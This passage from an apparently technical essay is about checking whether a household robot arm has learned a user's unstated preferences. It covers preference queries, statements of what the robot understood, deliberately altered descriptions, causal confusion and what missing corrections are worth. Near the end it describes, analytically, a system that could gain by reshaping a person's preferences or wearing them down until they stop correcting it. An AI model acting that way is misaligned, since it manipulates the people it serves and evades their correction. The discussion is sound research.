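A user's rejection of a path is probably more reliable than their explanation for it, because they can feel that a motion is wrong without knowing which feature makes it wrong.

### Questions that show what the robot believes

A preference query can also give the user information. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the example of a robot that knows where to stack plates but not how high to carry them. The question most informative to the robot may compare a low path that stacks the plates with a high path that doesn't. A user who sees this pair will reasonably think the robot hasn't learned where to stack them.

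To avoid this, the robot needs a model of what people infer from its questions. Habibian and colleagues summarise the robot's knowledge as $z$, which lists the average feature values of the paths it might take under its posterior, and how much those values vary. They assume that people expect questions to resemble this summary:

$$P(Q \mid z) \propto e^{-\lVert (\mu_Q, \sigma_Q) - z \rVert^2}$$

Here $\mu_Q$ and $\sigma_Q$ are the average and standard deviation of the features across the paths in the question. Suppose the mug robot is sure that closeness to the table should be 0.8, but its possible paths average 0.5 for distance from the laptop, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Two pairs are available:

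| Pair | Closeness to table | Distance from laptop | What the user would infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both paths low | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.8 | Unsure about the laptop only |
| One path rises over a fruit bowl | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.1 and 0.9 | Unsure about both |

The first pair favours the robot's true state, by a factor of about 1.2, over a rival state in which the robot is equally unsure about height. The second pair favours the rival by the same factor. One question therefore reveals little, but three that favour the same state give a combined factor of about 1.7. In simulation, people who could remember only the latest question never formed an accurate picture of the robot, while those who could remember three did.

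The robot then chooses the question that maximises

$$I(Q) + \lambda\, b(z^*)$$

$I(Q)$ is the information the robot expects to gain, $b(z^*)$ is the probability that the person would assign to the robot's true state after seeing the question, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. As the robot learns, it has less information left to gain, so its questions increasingly serve to show what it has learned. In simulation, people learned no more about the robot from questions chosen only to inform the robot than from random ones. When questions were chosen only to inform people, the robot learned no faster than it did with random questions.

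In an online survey, 50 people watched questions chosen to be revealing and correctly identified which preferences the robot was unsure about (p < .001). Two studies with a real Fetch arm compared the combined method with information gain alone. In one, ten people answered eight questions per task. They found the combined method's questions easier and more revealing (p < .01 for both), and rated the learned behaviour about equally under the two methods.

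The other study, also with ten people, is more relevant to checking. In one task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. People who saw the combined method's questions noticed that the robot hadn't learned this, while those who saw purely informative questions were unsure about everything, including what the robot had learned. In a dish-stacking task, participants could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready, which it typically was after two to four questions. They stopped after about six questions with the combined method, but answered all twelve when the questions were purely informative.

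These results are encouraging, but they only show that people can tell when a robot is unsure. They don't cover a robot that is confidently wrong, because the robot in the cup task was still uncertain about the missing preference. If the mug robot is wrongly certain that the user wants it to avoid the laptop, both paths in every question will go around the laptop, and the robot will look ready for use. The user needs a way to answer "neither, and you don't have to go around the laptop". That answer is easier to give for someone who knows what they want, such as a particular cup on a particular shelf, than for someone who only knows that the path feels wrong.

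### Statements of what the robot has understood

A robot can also tell the user what it has inferred from their teaching. *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) tested such "understanding statements" with 30 people who taught a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards. When the learner detected that the teacher probably misunderstood what it had learned, it named the rule they seemed to be teaching and a rival rule it couldn't yet exclude. Teachers then chose more informative cards, and rated the feedback as more useful, than with learners that reported only their own uncertainty. However, they weren't significantly more confident that they understood what the learner had learned. A user's confidence is therefore a poor measure of whether a statement has helped them.

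*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) describes a learner that uses pictures instead of words. It shows two arrangements of a table and marks the one it has inferred is preferred. The paper is about households where several people teach the same robot and none of them sees all the teaching. If the mug user's partner corrects the arm in the evenings, the user may spend the mornings teaching it things it has already learned.

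In the study, 101 people taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate, alternating with a computer teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. They saw no statements about the robot's beliefs, statements summarising its average belief, or statements chosen to correct what they probably misunderstood about the robot. Before continuing, they had to restate each statement by completing the sentence "The robot believes ...".

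The researchers measured how closely the weights the robot considers possible match the correct ones (alignment) and how much each participant's own teaching reduced regret. The table gives the effect of the targeted statements as the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences.

| Targeted statements compared with | Final alignment | Regret removed |
|---|---|---|
| No statements | 0.30 higher (p = .006) | 0.24 more (p = .038) |
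| Summary statements | 0.24 higher (p = .018) | 0.07 more (p = .476) |

These effects are small. If the differences between conditions follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.30 means that about 62% of people did better with the targeted statements than with none. Statements chosen for a particular teacher did not clearly improve that teacher's lessons more than a plain summary did.

The study also does not show whether people can tell when a robot has inferred a tacit preference incorrectly. Participants could check any statement against a picture of the correct arrangement, but the mug user has no picture of the right path to check against.

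### Rule lists written from a conversation

Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, present CLIPR, a system that puts everything it has concluded about the user's preferences into words. A language model asks the user a few questions and writes a numbered list of rules, such as always serving drinks cold. The robot then uses this list to make decisions, so the user can read exactly which rules it will follow.

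Thirty people aged 18 to 30 tried it on written kitchen scenarios, with no robot. Afterwards, 29 of them (96.7%) agreed that the rules accurately represented their preferences. But on average, decisions based on the rules matched the participant's preferred action in only 84.0% of the 14 scenarios similar to those used for learning and 87.3% of the 41 less familiar ones. The average participant had about seven mismatches in 55 scenarios, and some had many more.

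Even if the rules were true, the language model could have misapplied them, or the list could have omitted something. Almost everyone approved their list, so the researchers could learn little about how often the model's decisions would be right by asking only whether the rules looked accurate.

CLIPR checks the user's words against their earlier judgements, which is a useful safeguard. When decisions start going wrong, it can ask a question and propose a new rule, but it adopts the rule only if accuracy doesn't fall on decisions the user has already judged. In a test with a simulated user who gave contradictory answers, the system accepted 8 of 33 proposed changes across three data sets. If the mug user says "keep it away from my laptop", the robot could check whether that rule would have predicted their recent choices. Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that preferences are stable and that users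 can express them, so conversation alone may never produce the right rule for a tacit preference.

### When a false description sounds right

Words can direct the user's attention to a feature they may not have noticed, and they can expose a gross error immediately. If the robot announces "I have learned that you want hot coffee near your laptop", most users will object at once. If they only watched the robot carry coffee, they might see many trips before one passed close enough to the laptop to show the error. A sentence can also describe what the robot would do in situations that haven't come up yet, such as a child sitting at the table.

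But a user who can't state a preference may not recognise a false statement of it. Suppose the robot has wrongly attributed all the nudges to the laptop and says "You like the mug kept away from your laptop." The user agrees because this sounds sensible. If the robot had correctly learned to keep the mug low, it might say "You like the mug carried about 6 cm above the table", and the user might well doubt it. Approval may therefore depend more on how reasonable a description sounds than on whether it is true. The user may also adopt the false description and start pushing the mug away from the laptop, which would make the robot's error look correct.

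In choice-blindness experiments, people often defend a choice they didn't make, which suggests this risk is serious. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI-written answers, and sometimes showed them the rejected answer as the one they had selected. Participants detected only 9% of 200 swaps. Even those who later described the trick in a questionnaire had let most of their swaps pass. If the mug user accepted false descriptions this often, their approval would be almost worthless. The rate would probably be lower, because the user cares more about their own coffee than Wu's participants did about unfamiliar text, but nobody knows how much lower.

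Ordinary language is also vague about amounts. The user may agree that they like the mug carried "low" while imagining a different height from the one the robot has learned. The robot can avoid this problem by acting out the path or by showing pictures that make the scale clear.

### Altering the description on purpose

The checker can include some wrong conclusions to estimate how often a particular user approves them. The robot reads out several descriptions of the user's preference, a few of which the checker has altered, and the user says which are wrong. If three of six descriptions are altered and the user knows how many, guessing at random would get them all right only one time in 20.

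This control is an inference from the choice-blindness work, and no robot study seems to have tested it. Two studies come close. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), a robot sometimes deliberately failed to do what people had asked, and the people had to notice and say "stop". In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025), people corrected deliberately wrong demonstrations, and the findings suggest that seeing these and explaining their own reasoning helped them remember the robot's behaviour. But neither study asked people to recognise an error about their own preference. Participants in *Mirror Eyes* could compare the robot's action with their own request, and Narayan's participants were learning what the robot would do.

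It is safer for the checker to alter a description so that it contradicts something the user's repeated choices have already settled than to contradict whatever the robot has concluded, because the robot may be wrong and the altered version right. If the user picked the low path in 19 of 20 comparisons, wherever the laptop was, the altered description could be "You like the mug carried high, clear of everything on the table", which is false but sounds about as sensible as the truth. Rejecting an absurd alteration, such as "You like your mug upside down", would show only that the user was listening.

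If the user accepts the altered descriptions, the checker should disregard their approval of the others and go back to choices. If the user rejects the altered descriptions, their approval of the others counts for more, but only for descriptions that are about as difficult to judge. For example, a user who can tell high from low may still miss a false claim about the laptop.

The robot can run the same test with a motion instead of a sentence. It carries the mug along a path based on altered weights, and introduces that path in the same words it uses for the path it has learned. This is probably the better control for a tacit preference, because the user can react to the motion without interpreting a sentence. If the user rejects the altered motion but accepts the altered sentence, later checks should rely on motion.

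Telling the user beforehand that some versions will be wrong gives them permission to object, but it may also make them more alert than in daily use. The checker should run this test after the held-out comparisons, prevent the robot from learning from the answers, and reveal the alterations immediately. A false description could briefly change the preference it was meant to test, as swapped photographs did in one choice-blindness experiment.

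### Why the check needs bad behaviour

A real arm can safely show the user a mildly wrong path, but not one that pours coffee on them. However, leaving out all dangerous paths makes serious errors hard to find. Suppose the user's weight for uprightness is 1 and the robot has learned 0.3. With a weight of 0.6 on closeness to the table, the robot would tilt the mug another 27 degrees to carry it 6 cm lower, gaining 0.12 for height and losing only 0.09 for tilt. Under the user's weights, the loss for tilt would be 0.30.

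To find this error, the checker can ask the user to choose between a level path and a tilted one that is otherwise the same. With $\beta = 5$, the results depend heavily on how much tilt the checker is willing to show:

| Tilt of the worse path | Picks level path if weight is 1 | Picks level path if weight is 0.3 | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 degrees | 62% | 54% | about 360 |
| 54 degrees | 95% | 71% | about 20 |

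The last column uses the same 5% risk of error in each direction as the held-out test. Showing the worse behaviour makes the check about 18 times shorter.

General-purpose reward models, which score how well a robot in a video is doing its task, have a related problem. Developers train them mostly on successful behaviour. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared the scores from three of these models with human judgements from RoboArena, the collection of blind robot trials. On simple pick-and-place tasks, the models ranked pairs of attempts as people did 72% to 77% of the time. On tasks that involved using tools, they did so only 52% to 62% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot pouring nuts from a cup spilled some outside the plate, yet two of the models kept raising its score.

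The researchers then gave one of the models examples of failure. Written descriptions didn't help significantly. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding scores that showed when each attempt went wrong improved it by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. This supports their view that models need to see bad behaviour. However, they tested this on only one model, which used OpenAI's GPT-5 from 2025, and newer systems may judge better. The study also looked at whether a robot did a task well, on which people largely agree. A model of one user's taste could have the same gap, and other people's judgements couldn't be used to reveal it.

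Tian and colleagues say it is very hard to estimate how often a reward model rates bad behaviour as acceptable if it has been given only examples of good behaviour. This is their reply to those who argue that the model's uncertainty estimates could be used instead of collecting failures. Likewise, a checker who shows the user only good paths can learn how often the user approves those, but not how often they would approve a bad one.

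### What simulation costs in realism

Simulation is the obvious way to show dangerous behaviour, because a simulated arm can tip a full mug over a laptop repeatedly without damaging anything.

However, the simulated spill may not look like a real one. Tian and colleagues warn that simulators struggle with complicated physics and rare events, and recommend improving them with recorded failures from real robots. If simulated coffee stays in a mug at an angle where real coffee would pour out, the user may approve a path they would hate in the kitchen. Even with perfect physics, the user may react differently to a simulated spill because it can't burn them, and people's choices between robot paths seem to depend somewhat on how the paths are displayed.

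A checker can partly measure how much simulation changes the user's judgements by having the user judge some safe paths both in simulation and on the real arm. If the two sets of answers agree much less often than expected from the user's retest agreement, the simulation is changing them. If they agree about as often as expected, the checker has some reason to trust the user's simulated judgements of dangerous paths too, though fear of a real spill might still affect those judgements in ways that tests on safe paths can't reveal.

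Real accidents can fill some of the gap. Tian and colleagues urge robotics teams to stop discarding the failures that already happen in normal use. With the user's permission, a household robot could likewise keep a recording of a trip on which it spilled coffee and replay it next to a simulation of the same trip. If the user finds the simulated spill much less objectionable than the recorded one, the checker shouldn't assume that they would accept in real life the other paths they approved in simulation.

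## Checking whether the preference holds in other tasks and over time

Suppose the mug robot has passed every check so far. It predicts the user's choices, beats a rival model in blind trials, and gives an account of the user's preferences that the user agrees with. All this evidence comes from one kitchen over a few weeks. The robot could still be wrong about soup bowls, a rearranged table or what the user will want next spring. Users are unlikely to answer fifty comparisons a week for as long as they own the robot, so the checker needs a few scenes that would expose an error and a list of events in daily use that should prompt another test.

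### Right for the wrong reason

A robot may learn a feature that accompanies what the user cares about instead of the thing itself. This is called causal confusion. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed that held-out comparisons can miss it. They trained neural networks on comparisons answered by a program that knew the true reward, using 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person and scratching an itch. They then trained one robot to maximise the learned reward and another to maximise the true one.

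| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, most of the recorded movements brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. The network learned to give more reward as the signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's decreased. This works like distance until the spoon passes the face, when the difference turns negative and the reward keeps rising. The robot therefore tried to move the spoon behind the person's head. It scored 277 under the learned reward, compared with 124 for the properly trained robot, but under the true reward it scored −27 and the properly trained robot scored 129.

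The mug robot could make the same mistake if the laptop always sat at the right end of the table. How far the mug is to the left of the laptop would then predict the user's choices as well as its distance from the laptop does. If the user later moved the laptop to the left end, the highest-scoring path would carry the mug over the laptop to the other side.

Held-out comparisons miss such errors because they usually show the same kinds of path as the training data. The robot plans by searching for the path with the highest score, and this tends to find paths whose scores are too high. The checker should therefore compare the path the robot rates best in each new scene with one the user has already accepted. Higher accuracy on familiar pairs does not replace this check. Tien and colleagues found that some networks with 99.5% accuracy produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

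*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness using a simulated arm that should always handle the larger of two cubes. In the picking task, the larger cube was red throughout training. When the researchers swapped the colours, accuracy fell from 98% to 54%. With camera images, it fell from 83% to 17%, far worse than guessing, so the network had mostly learned to favour the red cube.

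Adding a reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger", raised accuracy after the swap from 60% to 82% when the network learned two tasks together. But a user with a tacit preference may give the wrong reason, and Hwang and colleagues assume that reasons are reliable. More varied tasks also helped, even without any reasons. When the network learned from images of four tasks, two of which had a larger cube that was blue, its accuracy on picking after the swap rose from 17% to 53%. A program supplied all the answers in these experiments too.

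### Scenes that separate the explanations

To break a correlation, the checker first lists the explanations that fit the user's past choices. Suppose the user has always picked the low path over the high one, and both the laptop and the newspaper have always been next to the high path. The user might care about height, the laptop or the newspaper. Moving the two objects gives four scenes:

| Position of the objects | Choice if height matters | Choice if the laptop matters | Choice if the newspaper matters |
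|---|---|---|---|
| Both by the high path, as usual | Low | Low | Low |
| Only the laptop by the low path | Low | High | Low |
| Only the newspaper by the low path | Low | Low | High |
| Both by the low path | Low | High | High |

All the explanations predict the same choice at the usual table, so the user's answers there can't tell them apart, however many there are. Any two explanations predict different choices in two of the other three scenes. If the checker shows each of those three scenes three times and the user answers correctly 92% of the time, the true explanation will match more answers than either of the others with a probability of at least 98%. The two paths in each scene should be alike except for the feature being tested, since a user who always picks the low path may like it for being shorter.

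Some scenes should test when the preference stops applying. Ngui and colleagues, who taught robots by rearranging objects, tried to teach a robot to avoid a laptop only when carrying an open cup. They gave it equal numbers of examples with open and closed cups, and labelled the closed-cup examples as showing no preference. An older method had no information about the cup, so it learned to avoid the laptop in both cases. Two models that represented the objects and their properties as a network learned almost perfectly that the laptop didn't matter when the cup was closed. The mug user could compare the same two paths with a full mug, an empty one and one with a lid. If they want even an empty mug carried low, spills are probably not the reason.

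Each new task requires its own comparisons. In the driving study by Basu and colleagues, people's preferred driving style depended on the manoeuvre. Similarly, someone who likes coffee carried low may want a tall vase carried differently. There is a proof that testing a robot in two environments can be enough to certify it everywhere, but the proof assumes a tester who already knows the person's exact values, so it doesn't help here.

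### What the 2026 household studies measured

Several recent studies test whether robots can apply a preference in new surroundings, but mostly with preferences that people can state. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a simulated benchmark with 37 preferences, such as avoiding part of a table or placing a mug with its handle outward. The satisfaction score counts only if the robot also completes the task. The best model without preference training completed 97.5% of tasks that came with a preference about motion but scored only 24.4% for satisfying it, so a high completion rate does not show that a robot is following its user's preferences.

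After training on demonstrations, the model's average satisfaction score was 82.5% in familiar layouts and 28.4% in new ones. Much of this drop came from failing at the chore itself, since task success fell from 85.0% to 37.5%. Dividing satisfaction by success gives a score for completed tasks of about 97% in familiar layouts and 76% in new ones. With the same number of demonstrations, spreading them over more layouts worked better than giving more in each layout. In another test, the model trained on two preferences together and on the first alone, then had to follow only the second. It completed 37.5% of those tasks but never satisfied the second preference.

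Li and colleagues included only preferences that can be put into words and scored automatically, so none had to be tacit. Fifteen people rated the preferences' plausibility at an average of 8.35 out of 10, but the researchers did not run a study with a real robot or a long-term user study. The results show whether a robot can carry out a known preference in a new layout. That is an easier problem than the mug robot's.

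*Pack It My Way* (Kotapati, Gao and Lin, 2026) tested corrections with a real robot arm and 12 participants. The robot placed an object in a box, and the participant corrected the placement once, either by guiding a human operator or by speaking to a voice agent. The researchers then rearranged the other objects and had the robot apply the correction again. Protection of a fragile object didn't change significantly. Compactness improved, although the robot had learned nothing more. Grouping of related objects got worse with the voice agent (p < .05), probably because the robot had stored "belongs with that object" as a fixed direction and distance.

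The researchers told participants which objects were fragile or related, and the voice agent accepted only a short list of commands. The compactness score was higher for tighter packing even though participants could ask for loose packing, so a robot could obey and still score badly. A household check should also include the user's judgment of the new arrangement.

*PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) comes closer to tacit preferences because its robot learns from what people do, comparing the tasks a user does alone with those they hand over. In one scripted scenario, the user did low-reaching tasks alone, asked the robot for help with high ones, and then said only "help me with the laundry". In at least nine of ten trials in each of three scenarios, one of the robot's top two suggestions helped with the laundry and matched the pattern of earlier requests. But the researchers wrote the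 patterns themselves, and a real user could probably have put this preference into words by saying "I don't like reaching up".

In *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), 18 people taught a robot facts such as which mug was theirs by answering questions through smart glasses. Eleven liked being asked during the task best. The study mainly measured how burdensome the teaching was, and it covered knowledge people could easily state.

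### What silence is worth

In daily use, the checker's most plentiful evidence is the absence of corrections. Let $u$ be the share of runs the user dislikes and $c$ the share of those that they correct. If runs are independent, the chance of seeing no corrections in $n$ runs is $(1-cu)^n$. With 95% confidence, the unwelcome rate is then at most

$$u_{\max} = \frac{1 - 0.05^{1/n}}{c}$$

| Share of unwelcome runs the user corrects | Highest plausible unwelcome rate after 59 quiet runs | Quiet runs needed to get below 5% |
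|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | 59 |
| Half | 10% | 119 |
| One in five | 25% | 299 |
| One in ten | 50% | 598 |

A user who never corrects the robot provides no evidence at all, however many quiet runs there are.

The limit also applies only to the mix of scenes in those runs. Suppose the laptop was in a new place on three of the 59 runs. Even if the user corrects everything they dislike, three runs without a correction are compatible with the robot doing something unwelcome up to 63% of the time when the laptop moves.

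In the shape-sorting study by Wang and colleagues, people tended to let the less competent robot fail rather than correct it, even though their only job was to watch the arm and a shape heading for the wrong hole is an obvious mistake. Someone reading email probably corrects a robot far less often when it carries a mug along a mildly annoying path.

One likely reason users don't correct a robot is the effort it takes. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) notes that people find it hard to control all of a robot arm's joints precisely enough to show an exact motion, and that when a robot updates its behaviour in batches, they may not know which correction taught it the task. A user who pushes the arm and sees no result may reasonably give up. People can also show displeasure without intervening. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes*,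 some people frowned or looked away when the robot made a mistake, but participants differed noticeably in how expressive they were.

The user may also have come to like the path. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their original preference was weak. Putting up with a path for months might have a similar effect. None of these studies followed a household long enough to show how often people stop correcting a robot to avoid the effort, out of resignation or out of habit.

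The checker can make it easier to complain, for example by adding a button that marks a trip as bad. If complaints then rise, the effort of complaining was probably part of the reason there were so few before. A blind comparison with a different path can help identify resignation, because a resigned user should pick the alternative, while a user who has grown used to the current path may keep it.

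The checker can also estimate $c$ directly. With the user's general consent, the robot occasionally takes a harmless path that the user has repeatedly rejected, and the checker counts how often the user corrects it. If the user corrects six of ten trips, $c$ could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. At 26%, 59 runs without a correction would only put an upper limit of about 19% on the unwelcome rate. The robot shouldn't learn from these trips, and too many would teach the user that correcting it is pointless.

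### Has the user changed, or was the robot wrong?

When a user starts correcting the robot again after a month without corrections, their preference may have changed, or the robot may have been wrong all along and only now encountered a scene that reveals the error. The checker can repeat 20 comparisons the user answered earlier. If the user normally gives the same answer 85% of the time on a retest, about 17 answers should match. A user whose preference hadn't changed would match on 13 or fewer only about 2% of the time, while one who had reversed their preference on half the pairs would almost always do so. If the old answers still hold and the robot's errors are mostly in new scenes, the robot's model was probably wrong from the start. Changed answers suggest that the user's preference has probably changed.

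The checker must keep the wording of the questions the same, because a change in wording can be mistaken for a change in preference. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that changing only the question could shift the preferences people expressed. The checker should also repeat the comparisons on more than one day. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that hunger and arousal affect people's impatience and attitude to risk, so a user may dislike a slow path before breakfast but be happy with it in the evening.

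A preference may also appear to change because someone else is correcting the robot. Suppose one resident's weights are (0.6, 0, 1) and another's are (−0.6, 0, 1), so one wants the mug low and the other wants it high. A robot that averages them learns (0, 0, 1), as if neither resident cared about height. The robot should record who made each correction and keep guests' corrections separate. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) offers a way to weigh several users' arguments for and against each option and revise the decision when their preferences change. An ageing user's corrections are harder to interpret, since a stiff shoulder can change how they push even when their preference is the same.

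Aliasghari and Nejat account for change by training only on the past seven days. This lets the robot adapt to an injury within a week, but leaves little evidence. At three trips a day, a week gives 21 runs. Even if the user corrects every unwelcome run, 21 runs without a correction can't rule out that 13% of runs are unwelcome. If a guest made all the corrections that week, the robot would learn the guest's preferences.

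If a user's preference changes over time, the robot may have caused the change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) say that an AI system influences someone if their preferences develop differently than they would have without it. They compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences to serve. Always serving the person's initial preferences can lock them into those preferences, and asking again may not help, because they may now want to stay as they are. A system that serves whatever the person wants at each moment can gain by changing what they want. In one example, Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 until he believes them, and at +100 afterwards, so showing them to him three times in a row scores higher in total than leaving him alone.

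A mug robot trained to minimise corrections over a month would have a similar incentive. It could learn the path the user prefers or wear the user down until they stop correcting it, and either would count as success. Judging the robot only by how content the user is at the end has the same problem, because it ignores their earlier objections.

No one can observe what a particular user would have wanted without the robot. As a rough substitute, the robot can return to its original path for two weeks before the user repeats the comparisons. If the new preference fades, it probably depended on exposure to the learned behaviour, but the robot may still have caused a preference that persists.

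Kanwal and Tran judge whether such influence is harmful by asking whether people would endorse the change on reflection and whether it came from manipulation. These criteria are more useful than trying to prevent all influence, since any robot that carries coffee every day will affect what its user is used to. But a tacit preference is hard to reflect on, and the person endorsing the change has already changed.

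### When to retest, and what to do meanwhile

The checker should set the triggers in advance, so that a run of good trips doesn't become a reason to put off testing. Reasonable ones for the mug robot would be:

- An object or piece of furniture moves somewhere that no earlier test covered, or the robot gets a new task.
- The user makes three corrections in ten trips. If they correct 5% of trips, this happens by chance in about 1% of such groups.
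- Someone moves in, or the user has an injury or illness that affects how they move.
- The robot's software changes in a way that could affect its features or planning.
- Three months pass without a test, even if there have been no corrections.

The numbers are only starting points, and developers could tune them on simulated users whose preferences change at known times, as *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) does for AI assistants. About 10% of its simulated users have preferences that never change, which makes it possible to measure how often a system reports a change that hasn't happened.

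Until the retest is done, the robot should save its old weights, stop updating them and behave cautiously. "Cautiously" needs a definition, because a very slow path may be exactly what the user dislikes. Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that can supply one. A system should act only if every version of the person's preferences rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. For the mug, the robot could replace doing nothing with a default path that the user has found tolerable, and take another path $\xi$ only if

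$$R_w(\xi) \ge R_w(\xi_{\text{default}}) \quad \text{for every plausible } w$$

Suppose the checker can't yet tell whether the user's weights are (0.6, 0, 1) or (0, 0.6, 1), and every path keeps the mug level:

| Path | Closeness to table, distance from laptop | Score if height matters | Score if the laptop matters | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.3, 0.4 | 1.18 | 1.24 | Yes |
| Low, beside the laptop | 0.9, 0.1 | 1.54 | 1.06 | No |
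| High, far from the laptop | 0.1, 0.9 | 1.06 | 1.54 | No |
| In between | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.36 | 1.36 | Yes |

The robot takes the path in between, which scores higher than the default under both sets of weights. The rule compares scores only within each set, so the two sets don't need a common scale. It can't protect a preference that none of the plausible weights represent, so the user still needs an easy way to stop the arm.

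The rule can also be too cautious. In some of the examples Carroll and colleagues studied, the only option it allowed was to do nothing. If the plausible weights differ enough, the mug robot will have only its default path left, and a user who has spent months teaching it will see the old behaviour return. The robot should tell the user why, and the checker should retest within days.
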